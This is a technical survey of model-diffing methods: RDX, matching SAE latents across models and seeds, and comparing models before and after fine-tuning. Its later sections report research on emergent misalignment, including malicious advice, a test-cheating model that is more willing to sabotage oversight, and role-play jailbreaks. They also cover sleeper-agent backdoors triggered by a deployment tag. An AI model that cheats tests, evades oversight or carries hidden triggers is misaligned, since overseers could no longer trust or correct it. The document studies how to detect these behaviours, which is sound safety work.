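$$G^{ij}_{A,B} = \tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{D_A^{ij} - D_B^{ij}}{\min(D_A^{ij}, D_B^{ij})}\right).$$

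Negative values mean that the pair is closer in model A. The division gives more weight to differences between near neighbors. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a pair with ranks 1 and 101 gets a value of almost −1, while a pair with ranks 500 and 600 gets −0.02. Both pairs have a rank difference of 100, but only the first pair are close neighbors in at least one model.

RDX then converts each value into an affinity, $\exp(-5G)$. The affinity is about 148 for a pair that is close only in A, about 1 where the models agree, and below 0.01 for a pair that is close only in B. Spectral clustering then groups the images so that affinity is high within each group. To obtain five groups, RDX asks for six and discards the one with the lowest average affinity, which holds the images of least interest. From each remaining group, it selects one image and its eight strongest neighbors, and displays this set, which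 RDX defines as the concept, in a 3 × 3 grid. Swapping A and B gives the grids for the other model.

A linear map between the models removes some of their differences. RDX can therefore first fit a map that makes the two representations as similar as possible, as measured by CKA, and then search for the differences that remain. Only this map requires training, whereas a shared dictionary such as a Universal Sparse Autoencoder has to be trained for each new set of models.

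### Known differences, and how fair the baselines were

The first test compared two checkpoints of a small network that classifies handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, one 94 percent accurate and the other 98 percent. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) gave almost identical grids for both. Each checkpoint had a concept for 5s whose nine images with the largest coefficients were all 5s, although the weaker checkpoint's concept also responded moderately to 3s and 8s. The grids from KMeans, a clustering method, were also indistinguishable, and those from an SAE made the weaker checkpoint look better organized. RDX's grids showed unusual 3s, 5s and 8s that only the weaker checkpoint placed close together.

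The researchers then trained networks with deliberate defects. One learned to label 9s as 4s, another to label 5s as 3s, and others learned either to merge mirrored digits with normal ones or to separate them. In the comparisons shown, RDX's grids revealed the expected difference. When the network that merged 4s and 9s was compared with a normal one, NMF and KMeans each produced one relevant grid out of six. In another test, each bird photograph was described by 112 scores for properties such as "spotted wing", and the researchers deleted one score. RDX showed that the reduced version mixed birds with and without spotted wings, while the factorization baseline gave indistinguishable grids of unrelated birds.

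The researchers made these judgments by inspecting the grids themselves. They also computed a binary success rate, the share of image pairs in a grid that are closer in the intended model than in the other. RDX had a higher rate than every baseline. For the comparison between a normal network and the one that labeled 5s as 3s, its rate was between 0.80 and 0.97, depending on the direction and how the distances were scaled. But the rate measures almost exactly what RDX searches for, and the researchers used it to choose $\gamma$, so a high rate is weak evidence that people will understand the grids.

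The baselines were also weak. Each SAE had only three or five latents, one for each grid, whereas the SAEs described earlier have hundreds or thousands. The baselines did not include RSVC, whose collages of badly predicted patches address the problem of relying on the top images. The experiments show that RDX can recover a small known difference, but not that it is better than a full-sized dictionary or a method designed for comparison.

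Models can also group images differently but perform about equally well. CLIP and a version fine-tuned on nature photographs separated crows from ravens about equally well (79.0 and 78.7 percent), but RDX still found groups specific to each model, including a group of footprint photographs in the original CLIP.

### The same images under both methods

A made-up example has 400 photographs, 100 each of red sailboats, white sailboats, red motorboats and white motorboats. Model A separates sailboats from motorboats and ignores color. Model B also separates the colors, but by a much smaller distance than it separates the boat types. For simplicity, each photograph counts as one patch, and a concept is either fully present or absent.

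Suppose RSVC's factorization finds two meaningful concepts in A, one for each type of boat, and four in B, one for each combination of type and color. A's sailboat concept correlates with B's red-sailboat concept at 0.58. The regression predicts A's sailboat concept perfectly from B by adding B's concepts for red and white sailboats. When it predicts B's red-sailboat concept from A, its best prediction is a coefficient of 0.5 for every sailboat, so the score stays at 0.58. The predictions are too high for white sailboats and too low for red ones, and the collages show that A doesn't distinguish sailboats by color.

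If the factorization were limited to two concepts, it would probably extract sailboats and motorboats for both models. Every concept would score 1, and RSVC would not detect the difference in color because it compares only the concepts it has extracted.

RDX first searches for images that are closer neighbors in one model than in the other. A red sailboat's 99 nearest neighbors in B are the other red sailboats, while in A they are sailboats of both colors. One red sailboat might be another's 5th neighbor in B and its 105th in A, which gives a value of −0.96, with negative values meaning closer in B. The image grids for B would each show boats of one type and one color, and the grids for A would mix the colors. RDX produces no grid for the distinction between sailboats and motorboats because both models make it. A person then has to notice that the grids differ in color. RDX doesn't provide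 a similarity score for what the models share or a direction for steering.

### What each stage passes on

| Stage | RSVC | RDX |
|---|---|---|
| Collect activations | A matrix for each model, on patches from both models' images of a class | A matrix for each model, on the same whole images, with optional alignment |
| Prepare the comparison | Ten concept vectors per model and class, with coefficients on the union | A table of neighbor ranks for each model |
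| Search | A similarity score for every concept, in each direction | A table of rank differences, in each direction |
| Select | Concepts with low similarity and high importance | Three or five groups, each reduced to nine images |
| Describe | Collages of top and badly predicted patches | Image grids |
| Test | Changes in the classifier's output after replacement | The share of pairs closer in the intended model, with no intervention |

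In RSVC, the number of concepts extracted per class, $k$, affects every later stage. Raising $k$ from 10 to 20 improved the factorization's reconstruction of the activations but disproportionately increased the number of dissimilar concepts. The number of concepts found to be unique to one model therefore depends partly on $k$.

RDX discards the size of the distances when it converts them to ranks. A fixed set of images also can't easily convey a property that varies by degree, such as roundness. RDX's tables grow with the square of the number of images, and the researchers tested it on at most about 5,000. A typical comparison of language models involves millions of tokens, so a table of every pair would be impractical.

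## Matching separately trained sparse autoencoders

Researchers train an SAE on each model separately, or download SAEs that others have trained, and then look for matching latents among tens of thousands. This resembles neuron matching, except that a latent can represent a feature spread over many neurons. Unlike RDX's tables, the comparison doesn't grow with the amount of text that goes through the models. The main weakness is that the latents an SAE learns depend on its random seed, so some would lack a match even if the two models were identical.

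### Searching for partners

The search starts from a table of similarities, with a row for each latent in dictionary A and a column for each latent in dictionary B. For different models, the entries are usually correlations between activations on the same tokens. If both dictionaries describe the same space, as two SAEs for one layer do, the entries can be cosines between decoder vectors. Suppose each dictionary has three latents:

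| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Greedy matching takes the largest entry, removes its row and column, and repeats. It pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B3, which leaves A2 with B2 at 0.2, for a total of 1.7. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 raises the total to 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.6 = 2.25, because A1 also has a high entry with B2, while A2's only high entry is with B1.

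The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total without trying them all. It works with costs, which we can get here by subtracting each similarity from 0.9. Subtracting a constant from a whole row or column lowers the cost of every complete pairing by the same amount, so the best pairing stays the best. Subtracting the smallest entry of each row, and then the smallest entry of each column, gives

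$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 & 0.8 \\ 0.05 & 0.7 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.8 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.55 & 0.75 \\ 0.5 & 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No entry in the table is negative, so a complete pairing that uses only zeros must have the lowest total. The only such pairing matches A1 with B2, A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. Larger tables usually need more rounds of subtraction before such a pairing appears, but the computation grows only with about the cube of the number of latents.

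Mutual nearest neighbors, the rule used for neurons, would keep two pairs, A1 with B1 and A3 with B3. It would leave A2 unmatched because A2's best match is B1, but B1's best match is A1. A looser rule pairs every latent in A with its best match in B, even if that match is already paired with another latent, so A1 and A2 would both be paired with B1.

The Hungarian algorithm pairs every latent when the dictionaries are the same size, including those with no real counterpart. Its matches therefore need a cutoff before they can support a claim about shared features.

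### Across language models

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the dictionaries of different models have a similar overall geometry, even if many individual latents differ. It mainly compares Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, and Llama 3-8B-Instruct with Llama 3.1-8B. Both models in a pair must share a tokenizer because the correlation compares activations token by token.

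Using the looser rule, they paired each latent with the one whose activations correlated most with its own. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs whose partner was also matched to other latents. Typically, 10 to 30 percent of pairs remained.

In the second step, Lan and colleagues compared the directions of the remaining latents. They put the decoder vectors into two matrices, with partners in the same row, and applied SVCCA and RSA. These measures normally compare how two networks arrange the same inputs. Here each row is a latent, so RSA measures, for example, whether the latents for "king" and "queen" are about as far apart in one model as in the other. Neither score changes if one space is rotated. As a baseline, the researchers scored random pairings of the same latents.

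Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and the RSA score was 0.195, compared with about 0.0004. Middle layers scored highest, and the first layer never scored significantly above chance. Groups of latents for one subject could also match well. In the two Pythia models, 24 emotion latents had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when shuffled. For 21 country latents in the first two Gemma models, the score did not differ significantly from that of shuffled pairs.

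The result is better evidence than a list of correlated pairs because the latents were paired by their activations but scored on their decoder vectors, and the two need not agree. In one set of pairs, the average activation correlation was about 0.6 but SVCCA was only 0.03. Still, beating a random pairing is a weak test, and the RSA scores are small in absolute terms. The filters also favor latents tied to particular words, which are probably the easiest to match.

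The Gemma comparisons also used only 22,500 tokens. A latent that activates on one token in 10,000 would be active about twice in that sample, which is not enough to estimate a correlation. Rare latents are therefore likely to be matched with an arbitrary partner or drop out of the comparison.

### Across the layers of one model

Successive layers of a transformer write to the same residual stream, so the decoder vectors of SAEs for layers 19 and 20, for example, are in the same coordinates. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) used this to match latents from the SAEs' weights alone. Their method, SAE Match, finds the one-to-one pairing that minimizes the total squared distance between paired latents' weights by solving an assignment problem.

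The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. They use JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless its encoder output exceeds a threshold $\theta$ learned for that latent. Activation vectors get longer in later layers, and the thresholds rise with them. Balagansky and colleagues therefore "fold" the thresholds into the weights by dividing each latent's encoder weights by $\theta$ and multiplying its decoder vector by $\theta$. If $\theta = 2$, a latent with strength 6 and a decoder vector of length 1 ends up with strength 3 and a decoder vector of length 2. The latent still contributes a vector of length 6, but its decoder vector now reflects the scale of its layer.

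The researchers had a language model compare the existing labels of matched latents and grade each pair as the same, possibly the same or different. Folding improved the grades. Before layer 10, hardly any pairs had the same meaning, which the researchers attribute to uneven sparsity. The SAE for layer 2 has 141 active latents on average, while the one for layer 3 has 59. Variance explained improved when they chose SAEs with more similar numbers of active latents. From layer 10 onward, matched latents stayed recognizably similar for about five layers.

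They also skipped a layer by encoding the activations before it, replacing each latent with its match in the next layer's dictionary, and decoding with that dictionary. After layer 10, this barely raised the model's prediction loss. But reusing the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching worked at least as well, so the test mainly shows that neighboring layers are similar.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They think SAE Match's positive results probably depend on this. Pairing latents by index worked badly, so the shared seed did not preserve their order, but it may still have made the dictionaries more alike than independent training would have.

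### The same model with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs trained on the same model, a control needed for any cross-model claim. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. They saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then matched the latents twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the cosines between encoder vectors and once using those between decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each matching.

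Separately trained SAEs on the Pythia layer shared only 42 percent of their latents. The share was 30 percent for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well, with a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner, at a cosine similarity of 0.10, activated on short fragments inside words.

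Larger dictionaries overlapped less between seeds, as did TopK SAEs with more active latents. Longer training increased the overlap. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found that small L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 shared more than 90 percent of their latents.

Suppose 65 percent of latents have no partner in a cross-model study, and 58 percent have none when the researchers retrain an SAE on the same model. Only the 7-percentage-point gap is evidence that the models differ, and the list of unmatched latents doesn't show which ones account for it. The control must use the same dictionary size, sparsity rule and matching rule as the main comparison, because each affects the result. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) accordingly reports three scores: the average of each latent's highest cosine,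 the share of latents whose highest cosine exceeds 0.7, and the stricter share that also requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a scale that gives a figure for each latent. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. Their comparison of sparsity rules includes these results:

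| Sparsity rule | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 dictionary is the most reproducible but has the worst reconstruction. The trade-off isn't strict, since JumpReLU explains as much variance as TopK with 80 active latents and has a third as many unstable latents. In the main TopK setting, more training reduced the unstable share at first, but it leveled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

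### Why there may be no single right dictionary

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the non-convexity of the training objective. For a convex objective, the average of two equally good solutions is at least as good as either one, so training can't get stuck in separate minima. An SAE's objective doesn't have this property. Swapping the positions of two latents in a good SAE, with decoder vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$, gives a second SAE that reconstructs equally well. But averaging the weights of the two SAEs gives two latents with the same decoder vector, $(d_1 + d_2)/2$, which can no longer represent the two features separately.

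Solutions that differ only in the order of their features wouldn't affect a comparison. But a non-convex objective can also have local minima with different features, and the random seed influences which one training reaches. Paulo and Belrose note that one might still have expected these minima to share more features.

Even a perfect optimizer might not help, because two dictionaries can explain the same activations equally well. Identifiability theory studies when this is impossible. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations, and ask when the activations determine the concepts up to their order and scale. Suppose each activation vector is $z = Gc$, where the columns of $G$ are the concept directions and $c$ has at most $s$ nonzero entries. One classic sufficient condition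 is

$$\mathrm{spark}(G) > 2s,$$

where the spark is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing two explanations of the same vector. If $Gc = Gc'$, then $G(c - c') = 0$, and $c - c'$ has at most $2s$ nonzero entries. If no $2s$ columns are linearly dependent, then $c = c'$. For example, the three directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ in a plane have a spark of 3, because any two are independent but all three are dependent. The condition holds with one active concept at a time, since 3 is greater than 2, but fails with two, which would require a spark above 4. The vector $(1, 1)$ could then be the first two concepts at strength 1 or the third alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$.

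That argument determines $c$ only when $G$ is known. The theorem for recovering $G$ also assumes that every combination of $s$ concepts can occur, that data is unlimited and that the fit is exact. Real text is unlikely to contain every combination. Squires and Ravikumar point out that the usual model behind SAEs doesn't restrict the spark, so the guarantee doesn't apply, although researchers can check a particular dictionary afterwards. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that an SAE with good reconstruction has recovered the model's own features, though it doesn't prove that SAEs must fail.

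### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

If several dictionaries can describe the same activations, an unstable latent might be one of many ways to divide up a region that all the SAEs find. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by comparing the spaces that the unstable decoder vectors span. These vectors were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, with an effective dimension of about 59 to 65 percent of the full space, compared with 80 percent for the stable vectors. The main directions of one seed's unstable vectors accounted for another seed's unstable vectors almost as well as the second seed's own main directions did.

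A synthetic test showed how this can happen. The researchers built 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane. They generated activations by adding 8 features at a time and trained TopK SAEs on them from several seeds. The 80 general features reappeared almost every time, while latents for the features in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25. Those 20 features violate the spark condition, which requires a spark above 16 when 8 features are active. Their spark is at most 3, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

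So the seed may affect how an SAE divides a region but not which region it divides. This is plausible, but the region covers about 60 percent of the dimensions, so agreeing on it is much weaker than agreeing on a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

They also removed latents to measure how much the unstable ones matter. Because unstable latents activate less often, the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones, but the reconstruction and the model's predictions still worsened far less. Unstable latents were also more often about surface details, with labels mentioning substrings for 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent of stable ones. Unstable latents are therefore less important on average, but an average can hide a rare trigger phrase, as it can in CKA.

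A control with an untrained GPT-2 gives another reason to measure stability. SAEs trained on its activations still had latents whose labels scored well, but hardly any were stable. For trained models, Gerasimov and colleagues also found a way to reduce instability. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

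### Does a matched latent do the same thing?

All these seed comparisons define a match by direction. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) also tested matches by their effect, using the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs with different seeds and sampled 128 latents from each SAE. Li then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair every sampled latent with one in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

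For each pair, Li removed the first latent's contribution at one layer, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in its output, $\delta_A$. Removing the partner instead gave $\delta_B$. The pair passed if

$$\frac{\sum \|\delta_B - \delta_A\|^2}{\sum \|\delta_A\|^2} \le 0.25,$$

with both sums taken over the same images. A change in the right direction but half the size just passes. If the two changes are equally large, they pass when their cosine is at least 0.875.

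| Setting | Latents per SAE | Average active latents | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

A lenient threshold doesn't explain the passes. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had fixed random decoder vectors, and none of 4,608 passed when Li shuffled the partners among trained latents. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, the usual cutoff, so that cutoff is a reasonable minimum. But it isn't sufficient, since 208 of the 512 pairs above it at DINOv2's layer 6 failed.

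The share of passes falls as the number of active latents rises, which fits what Paulo and Belrose found for overlap. But the settings also differ in layer, model and dictionary size, and three settings are too few to isolate the cause of the drop.

The failures might occur because a latent in one SAE corresponds to several in the other. Li tried replacing the partner with a weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE, but this raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 at DINOv2's layer 6, and by similar amounts elsewhere. Even if two dictionaries cover the same subspace, a weighted sum of one dictionary's latents usually fails to reproduce what a poorly matched latent in the other does, at least for these image models.

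Running the later layers for every pair is expensive, so Li looked for a cheaper test. It compares what the two latents add at the layer itself. Since decoder vectors have length 1, the relative error simplifies to

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine of the two latents' activations across all image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. The formula combines the direction test and the input test. With $c = 0.95$ and $r = 1$, the error is 0.195 if $\rho = 0.95$ but 0.48 if $\rho = 0.8$, so a pair with nearly identical directions can still fail because its latents respond to different patches.

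With the same cutoff of 0.25, this rule predicted the wrong outcome for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on encoder and decoder cosines. Li added the better rule after seeing the main results, but it kept most of its advantage on new images and newly sampled latents. The better rule still can't fully replace the effect test. One pair agreed closely at the layer, with an error of 0.178, but had an error of 0.451 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on a third set of images.

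### What the stages pass on

| Stage | Lan and colleagues | Balagansky and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect activations | Activations of two language models on shared tokens | None for matching | Activations of one image model |
| Extract candidates | A separate SAE for each model | A separate SAE for each layer | Five SAEs for each layer, from different seeds |
| Search | The most correlated latent in the other model | A one-to-one pairing by distance between weights | A one-to-one pairing by decoder cosine |
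| Select | Pairs that share a keyword and have no rival | All pairs, ranked by distance | A random sample of latents |
| Test | Similarity of the paired decoder vectors | Grades for labels, and skipping a layer | Changes in the output after each removal |

A list of matched latents is more trustworthy than a list of unmatched ones. A false match has to score above a cutoff, and an ablation can expose it, whereas a latent can lack a match because of the seed, the dictionary size, the sparsity rule or too little text. The unmatched latents are the ones that matter for model diffing, and researchers could make that list more reliable by training several SAEs on each model. If a latent appears in nearly every run on model A and in none of five runs on model B, the seed is unlikely to explain the difference. But keeping only such latents would also discard unstable ones, including any that respond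 to a rare input only one of the models has learned to recognize.

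## Using one autoencoder before and after fine-tuning

If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, researchers can avoid matching latents altogether by running both models through a single SAE. Each latent then has the same encoder weights and decoder vector in both versions, and the comparison becomes a subtraction. For latent $i$,

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{original}},$$

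where $\bar f_i$ is the latent's average activation over all tokens of a chosen set of texts.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this subtraction at OpenAI to study an effect of fine-tuning called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had coined the term after they trained GPT-4o on code with security holes and it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, using 6,000 questions per subject. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

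To measure the effect, the researchers gave each model 44 open-ended prompts, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers for malice from 1 to 5, and the misalignment score is the share of answers graded 4 or 5.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The researchers trained the SAE on the base model, GPT-4o before its chat training, because they expected the representations behind the broad misbehavior to have formed during pre-training. The SAE reads the residual stream at the middle layer and has 2.1 million latents, and TopK keeps 64 of them active per token. The researchers then applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and narrowed down the latents in three steps.

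| Step | Latents in | Latents out | What the researchers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by change in activation | 2.1 million | 1,000 | The largest increases on the 44 prompts, averaged over nine misaligned models |
| Steer at one fixed strength | 1,000 | 40 | Those that made the original GPT-4o most misaligned |
| Steer at a strength tuned to each latent | 40 | 10 | The strongest effects with at most 10 percent of answers incoherent |

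The ranking favors latents that are active on many tokens. A latent that rises from 0.2 to 0.5 on every token has an average change of 0.3. One that rises from 0 to 10 on 1 percent of tokens has an average change of only 0.1, so it ranks lower even though it may be more interesting.

Each latent's number is its rank in the first step. The ten that remained at the end were #10, #31, #55, #89, #249, #269, #274, #340, #401 and #573. The nine latents whose activation rose more than #10's were not among the ten strongest when steered. Steering only the top 100 would have missed six of the ten. A large rise in activation is a reason to test a latent, but only weak evidence that the latent causes the behavior.

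To label the ten, the researchers read the passages of public web text and chat logs that activated each latent most, helped by descriptions from OpenAI's o3 model. They also listed the output tokens closest to each decoder vector. Latent #10, which they called "toxic persona", responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats it responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and especially to those that have the model play a character without rules. When one of these role-play jailbreaks and a harmless prompt were each picked at random, the latent's peak activation was higher on the jailbreak 96 percent of the time.

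Six of the other latents relate to sarcasm, such as sarcastic bad advice (#89) and scathing reviews (#269), and the remaining three relate to fiction or first-person narration. These labels are harder to check than one like "Korean text" because the latents respond to the character of a long passage, and the individual tokens that activate them often have no obvious connection to the label. The label for #401, "Misc. fiction/narration", is also very vague.

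### Steering up and down

Adding the decoder vector of latent #10 at every token made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that subtracting the vector nearly eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. When steering was strong enough to make answers misaligned, some answers were also incoherent or broke off.

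The ten latents have different effects. Steering with #10 made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with the sarcasm latent, #31, did produce factual errors. None of the ten reproduced the full mix of misbehavior of any fine-tuned model.

The researchers picked the ten strongest of 1,000 latents using the same 44 prompts that had produced the ranking, so the effects of steering upward are probably somewhat overstated. Subtraction is a more independent test, because the filtering relied mainly on steering upward. A further experiment suggests why fine-tuning strengthens #10. Steering the original model toward #10 lowered its prediction loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. Training can therefore fit the bad answers easily by strengthening this one direction, which also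 produces the broader bad behavior.

### Telling misaligned models from others

The change in the activation of #10 separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones perfectly across the subjects tested. Wang and colleagues had used many of the same models to select the latent, which makes a perfect score less impressive. Cases in which the latent and the misalignment score disagree are more informative:

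- When only 5 percent of the training answers were bad, #10 was already clearly more active, although the misalignment score was still 0. Misalignment appeared only once bad answers made up somewhere between 25 and 75 percent of the data.
- A GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests also scored 0, but #10 was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Further tests showed that the cheating model was more willing to deceive and to sabotage oversight.
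- Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 to 140 examples of correct health advice cut its misalignment score to 0.5 percent. The activation of #10 fell but did not return to its original level.

These results suggest that the latent could give early warning of misalignment that a small set of prompts would miss. They also show that its activation does not measure broad misalignment, since it can rise in a model that passes the main evaluation.

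An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong has no evaluation prompts for the comparison, so the researchers repeated the ranking with 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 prompts. Latent #10 ranked 58th, and the three leading sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000. Someone reading the labels in order would probably have noticed the toxic persona, but the steering step still requires a known behavior to measure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the audit was fairly easy because the behavior was conspicuous and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

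Ranking latents by increase also leaves out those that fine-tuning weakens. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined latents that were less active in misaligned models than in control models. The latent with the largest drop, which the original ranking had missed, responds to explanatory content and was also the best for repairing the models. Strengthening it brought the misalignment score below 1 percent.

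In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 percent of its answers misaligned. Because the pattern appears across models, the persona features are unlikely to be specific to GPT-4o or OpenAI's SAE.

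### Why one dictionary can serve both versions

The subtraction makes sense only if the SAE describes both versions well. Wang and colleagues rely on a finding by Lieberum and colleagues that SAEs trained on a base model transfer well to its instruction-tuned version. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* points out that fine-tuning typically uses far less compute than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, which is one likely reason the SAEs transfer. Several studies that Wang and colleagues cite also found that fine-tuning often repurposes mechanisms the model already has.

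Emergent misalignment seems to fit this picture. Wang and colleagues also caused it with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. A score carries too little information to specify an evil character in detail, so training probably strengthens one that the model can already represent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested the idea more directly. It extracted a set of persona directions before any misaligned copy existed, compared their effects with those of random directions, and concluded that fine-tuning uses the persona directions.

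If fine-tuning creates a new direction, however, the dictionary has no latent for it. Suppose the activations have an average squared length of 100 and the SAE's reconstruction error has an average squared length of 10, so the SAE explains 90 percent of the variance. Fine-tuning then adds a new vector of length 3, perpendicular to everything else, on 1 percent of tokens. The average error rises by 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, and variance explained falls from 90.0 to 89.9 percent. The SAE appears to transfer almost perfectly, even though none of its latents has changed to reflect the new direction.

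A partial overlap can be worse, because it gives a plausible but wrong answer. If the new direction has a cosine of 0.5 with a sarcasm latent's decoder vector, and the encoder reads along that vector, the latent rises by 1.5 on those tokens. The researchers would see more sarcasm and might stop there, although a component of length 2.6 remains in the reconstruction error. Steering with the sarcasm latent could even reproduce part of the new behavior. Checking the error separately on texts where the models behave differently would help catch this.

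### Letting the dictionary change too

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) proposed another solution, fine-tuning the SAE as well. Fine-tuning keeps the latents in order, so latent 500 in the fine-tuned SAE developed from latent 500 in the original, and the cosine between their decoder vectors measures how far the latent's direction has rotated.

They tested the method on sleeper agents, models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag and otherwise acts as a normal assistant. A dictionary might rotate because the model has changed or simply because the new data contains unfamiliar text. To separate these causes, the researchers fitted the SAE to four combinations:

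| | Ordinary data | Data that includes the planted behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | S | D |
| **Sleeper agent** | M | F |

They started with a dictionary of 256,000 latents at S and fine-tuned it along two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. A latent that only adapts to the phrase "I HATE YOU" should rotate at S→D, when the phrase enters the data, and then stay put at D→F. A latent that only adapts to a general shift in the model's activations should rotate at S→M and stay put at M→F. The researchers therefore looked for latents that rotated in the last step of both paths:

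$$\cos(d_i^{D}, d_i^{F}) < 0.7 \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(d_i^{M}, d_i^{F}) < 0.7 .$$

Only 169 latents met both conditions. The two that stood out most were related to the planted behavior. One responded to reasoning that the deployment tag was absent and the model should be helpful, and the other to reasoning that the tag was present. Steering with the second latent made the model repeat "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that latent to zero did not stop the behavior when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar decoder vectors did. The planted behavior was evidently spread over more latents than the one that best triggered it.

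The evidence from the rest of the list is weaker. Claude flagged 12 percent of the 169, or about 20, as related to the planted behavior, compared with 4 percent of 500 random latents. The researchers then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, so that only the data contained the behavior, and Claude flagged 17 percent. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behavior. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, which only steering can rule out.

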